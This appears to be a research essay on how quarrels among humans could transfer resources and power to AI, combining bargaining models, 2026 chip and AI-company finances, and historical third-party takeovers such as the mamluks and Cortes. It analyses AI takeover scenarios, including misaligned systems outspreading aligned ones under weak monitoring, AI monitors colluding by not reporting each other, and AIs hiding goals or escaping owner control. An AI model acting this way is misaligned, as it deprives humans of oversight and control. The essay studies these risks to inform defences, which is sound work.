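When everything humans lose in the quarrel is destroyed, AI's share of resources rises from 10 to 12.5 percent even though AI receives nothing. An AI that only wanted to run its own data centre would not care, since it has 10 units either way. But shares matter if humans and AI might fight. In a model that Baliga and Sjöström review, each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the weapons. If weapons are proportional to resources, the quarrel raises AI's chance of defeating all humans together from 10 to 12.5 percent.

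Anyone who stays out of the quarrel, as some neutral powers have done in past wars, gains share in the same way. If a neutral country held 10 of the 90 human units, its share would also rise to 12.5 percent. AI systems gain no share if they lose the same proportion of their units as humans do. If humans lose 18 units and AI loses 2, AI's share stays at 10 percent. If humans bomb the power stations that AI runs on, its share could fall.

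Waste raises AI's share of power much less than a transfer of the same size, at least at first. If humans start with 90 units and AI with 10, destroying 20 of the humans' units adds 2.5 percentage points to AI's share, while handing them over adds 20. The gap narrows as AI's share grows. If each side starts with 50 units and humans lose 20, AI's share rises to 62.5 percent if the quarrel destroys them and to 70 percent if AI receives them. Dismissing waste as a minor problem is therefore more reasonable while AI holds little power than after it holds a lot.

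### When an AI gains on its own account

The table assumes that the AI's 10 units are its own, which requires that the AI direct them to its own ends and be able to keep them when humans object. An AI that secretly uses a data centre's spare hours for its own project meets only the first condition, because it loses those hours as soon as the owner notices and stops it.

If AI systems are property and obey their owners, AI starts with 0 units in the table instead of 10, and its share stays at zero however much is wasted. When an AI company sells advice to both sides of a quarrel, the payment goes to its human shareholders. Mohseni similarly argues that if AI remains a tool, humanity is really bargaining with the people who control it, and what matters is how much they care about other humans.

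Legal ownership protects shareholders less if an AI has aims of its own. Even if they own everything on paper, they benefit only if they can find out what the AI is doing and take the resources back. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which owners stop checking AI systems that have gone months or years without needing correction. The owners then lose both abilities, much as the boards do in Critch's production web.

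The same people would own the same shares throughout this story, so the accounts can be misleading about who received what others lost. Suppose the 20 units in the example go to a company whose AI no longer obeys it. On paper, other humans have received the units and AI's share is still 10 percent, but AI actually directs 30 percent.

Legal rights for AI would make such a transfer open and lawful. An AI that earned 10 units by working for both sides of a dispute would keep them, and courts would protect its ownership. Humans could still tax the AI or change the law, so their loss would become permanent only if they lost those powers.

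### Whoever controls what AI needs

An AI with its own money still has to pay for things it can't make, such as chips or electricity. Mohseni shows that even when an AI depends heavily on humans, they earn a lot from it only if they control a chokepoint, meaning something the AI can't get from anyone else.

In the model, several identical human groups can each supply an input the AI needs. Each group names a price, and the AI buys from the group with the lowest. If one group asks for more than it could get without a deal, another can undercut it, so the price falls until the seller is no better off than the others, however badly the AI needs the input. If some groups would be worse off than others without a deal, the seller ends up no better off than the second-worst-off group would be without one.

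Suppose access to a chip factory is worth 10 to an AI. Two human groups can each provide it, and a group that doesn't will earn 1 from other work. If the groups negotiate together, they might get 8 from the AI for one factory. The other group earns 1 elsewhere, so they have 9 to share. If they can't agree, they undercut each other until the price is 1, and they have only 2 between them. The AI keeps 9 of the factory's value instead of 2.

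The groups lose 7 by failing to cooperate, and the AI gains all of it. No human gains, and nobody seizes anything. Greenblatt's critics need a case like this, but it helps them only if the AI buys for itself. If the AI belongs to a company and obeys it, the 7 go to the company's shareholders.

Control of a chokepoint may benefit only a few people. Mohseni calculates an example in which 5 percent of the population controls what AI depends on. Even if the AI doesn't care about humans at all, this elite stays better off than before AI until the AI can produce 92 percent of its full output without human help. The rest of the population is better off only if the AI cares about them, even when it can produce just half of its output alone. Mohseni assumes that they have less bargaining power than the elite and more to lose from a conflict. Without those two assumptions, they would also be better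 off at the halfway point with an AI that doesn't care about them.

Some proposals would govern AI by controlling the supply of chips. This could preserve human leverage over AI, but whoever controlled the chips would hold that leverage. A government could use it to protect everyone or to keep most of the gains for itself.

### Where the money goes in 2026

Human rivals competing to build AI also pay suppliers of chips and data centres, as company accounts show. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is preparing to sell shares to the public and updated its results on 2 November in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), the company had revenue of $17 billion from July to September and spent $9.9 billion on computing. It made an operating loss of $567 million, partly because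 it had bought $5 billion of computing capacity on short notice, at significantly higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts.

Much of this money goes to the owners of data centres. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude to their own customers and compete with it. Amazon and Google are also Anthropic investors. These payments will grow. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that about half falls before the end of 2030.

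Data-centre owners in turn buy chips. NVIDIA, which designs them, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October, including $107.6 billion from data centres, and net income of $65.3 billion. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-centre sales, and smaller cloud companies and other businesses for $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

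Only part of this spending is a cost of failed bargaining, because much of it pays for things people want. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year, of which $2.38 billion went to serving customers. It estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. If several developers train similar models just to keep up with one another, an agreement could save some of that money, but the accounts don't show how much.

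NVIDIA's figures suggest where the wasted money would go. For every $100 of sales, NVIDIA spends about $25 on producing what it sells and $8 on running the company, which leaves an operating profit of $67. Suppose AI rivals spend 20 units on chips they wouldn't have needed under an agreement. About 13 units become profit for NVIDIA, and the other 7 cover its costs. Even if we count all 7 as destroyed, AI's share in the earlier example rises only from 10 percent to just under 11.

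That probably overstates the destruction, because some of NVIDIA's costs are profits for its suppliers. By the end of October, NVIDIA had promised $390 billion for future supplies, up from $279 billion three months earlier. It attributed the increase mainly to long-term contracts for memory chips. If memory is scarce and few companies can make it, those companies may also control a chokepoint.

A large loss in a company's accounts can also be mostly a transfer. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which $94 billion came from a rise in the value of notes and similar instruments. Investors can exchange the notes for shares, so the notes became more valuable as the company did. Under accounting rules, Anthropic records this rise as a loss, but the noteholders gained.

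These figures show who receives money now, but other people may control the resources later. Payment and control are already partly separate. Investors have put about $141 billion into Anthropic, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that its founders will largely run it indefinitely through a special class of share. Anthropic also said that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September, yet Claude owns none of the revenue this work helps produce. The company's accounts might look the same even if nobody there could change what Claude worked on.

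### Can those who profit from conflict keep it going?

A company that sells chips to both sides of a race has a reason to want the race to continue. To see whether it could stop the rivals from making a deal, suppose again that A and B each expect 0.4 from fighting, so they can settle on any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6. If they fight, they lose a total of 0.2. A supplier, C, earns 0.12 of that, and the other 0.08 is destroyed.

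If C promised A a reward for fighting, A would demand more than 0.4 in a settlement, but B would still concede up to 0.6. To rule out every settlement, C would have to promise more than 0.2, which is more than it would earn. Together, A and B could pay C 0.12 to accept a settlement and still be 0.08 better off than if they fought.

The disputants can outbid C because the conflict destroys some of what they lose instead of transferring it to C. If C received everything they lost, compensating it would use up everything they saved by avoiding the conflict. They could not outbid C if it gained more than they lost, for example because a war between its two strongest rivals would let it dominate them both.

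Outbidding NVIDIA would be expensive for its customers. If they bought $100 less of its products, NVIDIA would save about $25 in production costs and lose about $75 in profit, assuming its other costs stayed the same. The customers could fully compensate NVIDIA, but they would then keep only about $25 of the $100. They might also break competition law by agreeing to buy less.

C may have cheaper ways to block a deal than paying a whole country to fight. Suppose A's leader personally receives a tenth of whatever A gets and bears a tenth of its costs. Fighting is worth 0.04 to her, and the best settlement B would accept is worth 0.06. A bribe of slightly more than 0.02 will make her reject every possible settlement, and after paying it C still keeps almost 0.1 from the fight. The people of A could afford to outbid C, but they would first have to find out about the bribe and agree on who should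 pay.

Bargaining can also fail because a party can't pay enough now. Baliga and Sjöström describe models in which war occurs because a country can pay only out of its current output, which isn't enough to satisfy the other side. Similarly, two AI companies might expect to save a lot of money over the next decade by ending their race, but have too little now to compensate their suppliers.

C might also take the money and then encourage a fight anyway. Baliga and Sjöström study a similar problem between two countries, one of which may take a payment and then ask for more. They show that if both countries know each other's position and can pay enough, they can keep the peace with a series of payments, some of which may be very small. A and B could likewise pay C a little for each year they don't fight, so that C always has a payment to lose if they do.

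A and B could also give C a stake in their success. C earns 0.12 from a fight that costs A and B 0.2, so it would prefer peace if it owned more than 60 percent of both. With a smaller stake, C would gain less from a fight but would still prefer one. Amazon and Google are in the same position because they sell computing power to Anthropic and own part of it. When Anthropic wastes a dollar on services from one of them, that company gains its profit margin on the sale and loses its share of the dollar as an investor. It benefits from the waste unless its stake is larger than its profit margin.

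A supplier may not need to prevent peace, because rivals at peace may still arm against each other. In a model that Baliga and Sjöström review, two countries first decide how much to spend on weapons, and then the richer one offers the poorer one a payment not to attack. Suppose the richer country has 8 units of resources, the poorer one has 1, and a war would cost the poorer country 0.5. The poorer country spends its 1 unit on weapons, while the richer one spends 2 on weapons and pays the poorer one 1.5. They don't fight, but they have spent a third of their combined resources on weapons. An arms maker would have little reason to oppose this peace but good reason to oppose an arms-control treaty. A chip maker could likewise profit from an agreement in which AI rivals promised not to attack each other but kept racing.

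An AI with aims of its own could also be the third party. Suppose that humans hold 90 units and AI holds 10, and that a quarrel would destroy 10 of the humans' units and pass another 10 to AI, raising its share to 22.2 percent. If the AI can prevent the quarrel, humans could offer it the same share in return for peace. They would give up 12.2 units and keep 77.8, rather than the 70 the quarrel would leave them. The bargain would prevent the quarrel, but humans would still transfer some of their power to the AI.

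### Losing a fifth once, or a fiftieth every time

Humans who lose 20 percent of their resources in a single quarrel still have 80 percent. Repeatedly losing 2 percent of what remains eventually does more damage. After 12 such losses, humans have less than 80 percent of what they started with, and after 35 they have about 49 percent.

If humans start with 90 units and AI with 10, humans are left with about 44 units after 35 rounds. AI's share rises to 18 percent if all the losses are waste, and to 56 percent if AI receives all of them. In the second case, AI ends up with a majority of the world's resources, although humans never lost more than a fiftieth of their resources in a single round.

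Economic growth can hide this shift from people who look only at their own wealth, because that wealth keeps rising. Suppose everyone's resources grow by 3 percent in each round, after which humans waste 2 percent of theirs and AI wastes nothing. After 35 rounds, humans are 39 percent richer than when they started, but AI has almost three times what it started with. Its share has risen to 18 percent, just as it would without growth.

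Whether losses recur is also what divides Greenblatt, who expects companies to pay for alignment once, from Krueger, who expects them to keep paying. A model by Mohseni shows one way in which losses to AI could recur. It contains two variants of AI, and each grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. Aligned systems leave a share x_a of their resources to humans, while misaligned systems leave nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned system with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned systems spread if

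σq < x_a,

which means that they lose less to the monitors, on average, than aligned systems give to humans.

Suppose aligned systems leave 10 percent of their resources to humans, and misaligned systems lose half of theirs if caught. If monitors catch 30 percent of the misaligned systems, the average penalty is 15 percent, and these systems die out. If monitors catch only 10 percent, the average penalty is 5 percent, so misaligned systems keep 95 percent on average while aligned ones keep 90 percent.

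This small difference compounds. Suppose misaligned systems begin with 1 percent of all AI resources, and each generation's resources are proportional to what the previous generation kept. At first, humans receive 9.9 percent of AI resources. After 44 generations they still receive about 9 percent, so they may not notice anything wrong. After 85 generations they receive 5 percent, and after 126 they receive 1 percent.

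A failed bargain among humans could shift power to AI. Two companies that tell each other about misbehaving systems might together catch 30 percent of them. If the companies distrust each other and stop sharing reports, each might catch only 10 percent. The direct expense is small, because each company only has to do its own monitoring, but misaligned systems can now spread, and humans lose a little more power in every generation.

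Using AI systems as monitors adds another danger, because misaligned monitors may not report other misaligned systems. In Mohseni's model, the chance of catching a misaligned system then falls as such systems become more common. With the original 30 percent chance of detection, misaligned systems still die out if they hold less than a third of AI resources, but they take over if they hold more. If aligned systems left humans 14 percent instead of 10, this threshold would fall to about 7 percent. Leaving humans more gives misaligned systems a larger advantage, so it has to come with stronger penalties. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population of AI systems they watch.

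One very well-aligned AI can't make up for others that care too little about humans. In another of Mohseni's results, several AI systems care about humans to different degrees, and each would rather another system supported human welfare. The systems that care most give the most, so they grow more slowly than the rest. If even one system with some resources cares too little, the share that humans receive eventually falls to their pre-AI baseline or below.

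It is uncertain how fast this selection would happen. Hendrycks suggests that many generations of AI could pass within minutes, because programs are easy to copy and change. But new variants need chips to run on, and chip factories take much longer than that to build. Selection could be very fast when variants compete for existing chips, but much slower when they have to pay for new ones.

The model also assumes that AI systems can keep resources for themselves and use them to spread. In 2026 companies decide which systems to copy, and a company has good reason to get rid of one that steals from it. Mohseni counts this as a penalty and compares it to breeding domestic animals. The penalty protects owners better than it protects the public. Hendrycks gives the example of companies that replace the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". A system with the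 looser instruction may earn more, so its owner will want more copies of it. Other people then lose repeatedly, while the owner receives the gains for as long as the system obeys.

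## Historical conflicts in which a third party gained power

Rulers in conflict with a rival have sometimes lost power to people they hired, invited in or borrowed from. In most of the cases below, the rivals had a chance to settle first, though a settlement would not always have prevented the loss.

### Slave soldiers in Egypt

The Ayyubid sultans of Egypt bought young slaves, many of them Turks, and trained them as soldiers called mamluks. In *The Enigma of the Baḥrīyah*, Lev (2023) thinks that al-Salih Ayyub bought his first mamluks, years before he became sultan, to build a body of loyal men. Loyalty was hard to count on. An uncle later took Damascus from him while he was away, and the army he had gathered then fell apart. After becoming sultan in 1240, he created a mamluk regiment, the Bahriyya.

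While Louis IX of France was in Cyprus with a crusading army bound for Egypt, the Holy Roman Emperor offered to arrange a peace in which Sultan Ayyub would give up Jerusalem. One of Ayyub's closest advisers favoured a deal, because the army was tired and the sultan had other enemies in Syria. Ayyub refused, saying that his soldiers were more numerous and better equipped than the crusaders.

El-Merheb (2024), in *Louis IX and the transition from Ayyubid to Mamluk sultanate*, describes another chance in early 1250, after Ayyub died and his son Turanshah succeeded him. Louis held the port of Damietta, but his army was sick and short of food, and the two sides discussed exchanging Damietta for Jerusalem. One chronicler writes that the Egyptians dismissed the idea because they knew how weak the crusaders were. Another writes that Turanshah proposed the exchange and Louis demanded everything Saladin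 had conquered. In April the Egyptians captured Louis and destroyed his army as it retreated, and Turanshah claimed that 30,000 of the enemy had died.

The mamluks had done much of the fighting, and El-Merheb argues that Louis repeatedly let them present themselves as Egypt's protectors by refusing to settle. But victory made them less necessary. Thirty years earlier, during another crusade, a group of officers had plotted against Ayyub's father. He gave them money and larger land grants while the crusaders were in the country, then exiled them a year later and gave their grants to his own mamluks.

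Turanshah gave the best posts to followers he had brought with him. He had promised Alexandria to Aqtay, the commander of the Bahriyya regiment, but didn't give it to him. People said that when drunk he sliced the tops off candles and swore to do the same to the Bahriyya. On 2 May 1250 the mamluks attacked him and trapped him in a wooden tower. He offered Aqtay Alexandria again, but Aqtay had no reason to think he would keep his word once safe, and the mamluks killed him. This was a commitment problem of the kind Powell describes, and it probably did more to cause the coup than the failed talks with Louis. A peace with Louis might even have hastened the coup, since one chronicler says Turanshah wanted a truce so he could get rid of his father's officers.

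El-Merheb suspects that the Bahriyya plotted jointly with other officers of the old sultan, Ayyub. None of the plotters' candidates for the two highest posts came from the regiment. They made Ayyub's widow sultan and put an officer named Aybak in command of the army. She had Aybak killed in 1257 and died violently herself the same year. Lev calls the Bahriyya a small corps that lacked cohesion and eventually dispersed.

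Men who had begun as slave soldiers ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. Individual sultans fared much worse, and the historian Robert Irwin, quoted in Beaumont (2004), calls power at the top "very insecure". The war with Louis destroyed an army, but the coup did very little damage, and Egypt's land and taxes passed to the new rulers almost intact.

### Hired commanders in Italy

Italian cities in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries fought many of their wars with condottieri, commanders who supplied their own soldiers under contract. The wars killed people and ruined crops, while the condottieri collected much of the money spent on the fighting. Most condottieri never took control of a state. A commander without land needed a new contract when his old one ended, and his employer could hire a competitor. Venice executed one of its commanders, Carmagnola, in 1432 on suspicion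 of treason.

Francesco Sforza was the major exception. When the duke of Milan died in 1447 without a legitimate son, the citizens founded a republic and hired Sforza, the duke's son-in-law, to fight Venice. He beat the Venetians in 1448, then changed sides within weeks and marched on Milan with Venetian support. In 1449 Milan and Venice saw the danger and made peace, a bargain they had needed two years earlier. Sforza now held enough of the surrounding towns to keep food out of Milan without Venice's help, and the starving city accepted him as duke in 1450. His family ruled Milan until the French invaded in 1499, and then on and off until 1535.

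### Outsiders with local allies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Tlaxcala, a state that had long resisted the Aztecs, fought him at first and then joined him. The Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of their capital in 1520. According to Spanish chronicles, they then offered Tlaxcala an alliance against the Spaniards, and Tlaxcala's leaders debated the offer and refused. After decades of war, the leaders had little reason to trust an Aztec promise.

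By the final assault in 1521, Cortés had around 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. The war and smallpox killed enormous numbers of people on both sides. Spain then ruled the whole region, including its allies' land, for three centuries. Tlaxcala kept some self-government as a reward, so it lost less than the Aztecs did. It no longer faced a hostile neighbour, but it was now under Spanish rule.

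The East India Company, a British trading company with its own troops, gained control of Bengal through a quarrel inside the government. In 1757 Mir Jafar, a commander in Bengal's army, plotted with the company and a family of bankers to replace Bengal's ruler. Mir Jafar held his soldiers back at the battle of Plassey, the company won, and he took the throne. He could not pay the company and its officers all the money he owed them, and in 1760 they replaced him. His successor and two powerful allies fought the company and lost. In 1765 one of those allies, the Mughal emperor, granted the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

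Mir Jafar and the ruler he betrayed would both have done better to share power. Mir Jafar had promised the East India Company money for a single battle, but this became a permanent income that paid for an army the company used elsewhere in India. The company ruled until 1858, when the British government took over.

### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses these three conquerors to argue that an AI could take over the world from a weak starting position. He was answering the view that a would-be conqueror needs more power than everyone else combined. Francisco Pizarro began conquering the Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, sometimes from enemies with more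 cannon than he had.

Kokotajlo attributes the Europeans' success to modestly better technology and more experience of this sort of conquest, which taught them when they could break their word and how to recruit one local faction against another. They succeeded despite fighting among themselves, and Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might not need miraculous weapons or a united front with other AI systems to take power. He imagines a war between humans with AI advisers and humans without them, after which the advisers have "somehow" become the real rulers.

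Matthew Barnett and others objected that disease was responsible for much of the conquistadors' success in the Americas. When Cortés returned to the Aztec capital, smallpox had killed many of its commanders. Kokotajlo replied that the key was finding local factions willing to rebel, and that the necessary disorder is fairly common. He added a caveat limiting his claim to times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long history books. He has a fair point about Afonso, who succeeded without a plague or a civil war. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed.

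Another objection is that Kokotajlo chose famous successes. He answers that three such conquests by people from one small region can't be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors had few failures. But the cases are not independent, since he thinks Pizarro copied Cortés. Some conquistadors also failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, later marched about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them returned to Spanish territory.

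The analogy is weakest where Kokotajlo writes "somehow". Cortés wanted land and gold for himself, and his allies couldn't inspect or change his aims. The analogy therefore fits an AI that has its own goals and hides them from the people it advises. It gives no reason to think that an adviser that did what its owner wanted would end up in charge, so it doesn't undermine Greenblatt's argument about aligned AI. It is evidence against the view that a misaligned AI with few resources must be harmless while humans are divided.

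### A bystander in the First World War

The United States gained from World War I, which it didn't start and stayed out of until 1917. Britain and France sold investments in America and borrowed heavily to buy American food and weapons, and the United States went from owing money abroad to being owed it. By the early 1920s, European governments owed the American government about $10 billion. President Wilson had asked both sides for their peace terms in December 1916, but no settlement followed. The war killed around nine million soldiers, a loss far greater than any creditor's gain.

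This transfer only partly lasted. Almost all the debtors had stopped paying by 1934, and the United States had no practical way to force them to. It remained the world's richest country, but it already had the largest economy before the war, so Europe's failure to make peace can't explain all of its later position. Lending to both sides of a human conflict would similarly do an AI little good if the borrowers could refuse to pay and the courts took their side.

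### Did kings lose power quietly?

Kulveit expects the people in charge of AI-dependent institutions to lose power gradually, as British kings did, but a commenter replied that violence and the fear of it caused much of the kings' decline. The commenter cited two executed kings, James II of England, who lost his throne after defying Parliament, and the American colonists, who fought their way out of George III's rule.

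British history fits both accounts, at different times. Parliament won its main contests with the crown by force, in the 1640s and in 1688. After that, the crown lost power slowly. A monarch last vetoed a bill in 1708 and last dismissed a prime minister in 1834, and no army forced the crown to give up either power. We can't tell how much the memory of earlier revolts contributed.

Another participant questioned how much power kings had to lose. Medieval kings depended on great landowners, who tolerated a king because he could settle their disputes, but removed him if he became unpopular enough. An article on Mises Wire, a libertarian site, cites the historian Martin van Creveld's view that by the end of the fifteenth century people already saw the machinery of the state as separate from the monarch. Parliament was one of the disputants, so the state machinery is the closest thing here to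 a third party.

The commenter who stressed violence also thought that some aristocrats gave up privileges because writers like Voltaire had persuaded them, and he accepted that AI systems might persuade humans to surrender power in the same way. But he thought the French court read Voltaire partly because no equally witty writer was defending it. If AI makes good writing easy to produce, he argued, groups that favour human control could produce material just as engaging with 1 percent of the total effort. Kulveit disputed a different claim, that humans who stay much richer than AI will probably keep their cultural influence too. He argued that culture largely shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it can sway even the rich.

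In all these disputes, the power that kings lost went to other humans. The disputes show that an office can lose its authority while keeping its title, but they can't show that authority would pass to something that isn't human.

### Supply, cohesion and force

| Third party | Supply | Cohesion | Force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamluks | Egypt's taxes, new recruits | Weak | Defeated or deterred all rivals | Ruled until 1517 |
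| Most condottieri | Their employers' money | Varied | Their own companies | Took no state |
| Sforza | Towns of his own | Strong | Could starve Milan | Family ruled until 1499 |
| Spaniards in Mexico | Allies, then tribute | Weak | Relied on allies until they had won | Ruled for 300 years |
| East India Company | Trade, then Bengal's taxes | Fairly strong | Its own army | Ruled until 1858 |
| United States | Its own economy | Strong | None over its debtors | Most debts unpaid |

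The groups that kept power had a supply of money and recruits that the former rulers couldn't cut off, though not all of them had it at the start. The mamluks lived on the sultan's money until they killed him and took over its source. An AI that runs on rented chips and a public power grid is like an ordinary condottiere, because its owner can end the contract. It could escape this dependence by building its own supply, as Sforza did with his towns, or by gaining control over the people who supply it. Copying a program is also much quicker than buying and training a boy soldier, although each copy still needs hardware.

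Third parties sometimes kept power despite internal conflict. Mamluk leaders murdered one another for two and a half centuries and the conquistadors fought a civil war in Peru, but the winners did not hand the country back in either case. Rivalry among AI systems therefore does little to protect humans if none of the rivals would return control to us. It protects humans more if each system obeys a different human owner, because then the AI systems have no common interest in keeping humans out. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to coordinate well even while they compete, but the conquistador case doesn't show whether he is right.

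The cases differ most clearly in who controls force. Turanshah's other troops might have saved him, but their sergeants told them to stay calm. The adviser who had favoured peace, whom Turanshah had since dismissed, did nothing with the cavalry under his command. Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and police limit a government because they can refuse orders or let it fall. They worry that automated forces would remove this limit. The immediate gain would go to whoever commands the machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator with a robot army that follows every order, which would leave power with a human. It also warns that insiders or hackers could take over such an army by changing its instructions. The plotters of 1250, by contrast, had to win over or frighten many separate officers.

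A state could also become dependent on military AI without a coup. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a government might be unable to remove AI from its forces because an army without AI would lose to one that had it. If the AI obeys, the government can still choose its wars and aims, so it has kept power in the sense that matters here. If the AI stops obeying, the government has no other army to send against it, which is roughly what happened to Turanshah. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country should insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. A country would then have to want its enemy's army to stay under human command, even if it would prefer that army to be slow and confused. Such an arrangement would also need the kind of inspections that earlier arms treaties relied on.

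We can't estimate the likelihood of an AI takeover from these cases. Suppose outsiders were in a position to exploit 1,000 quarrels and took power in ten. Someone who studied only the five most famous takeovers would find that the outsider won every time, although the true rate was 1 percent. An estimate would require a list of all comparable quarrels, including those in which the mercenaries took their pay and went home. Even that estimate would cover only human third parties, whose employers could never read or rewrite their instructions.
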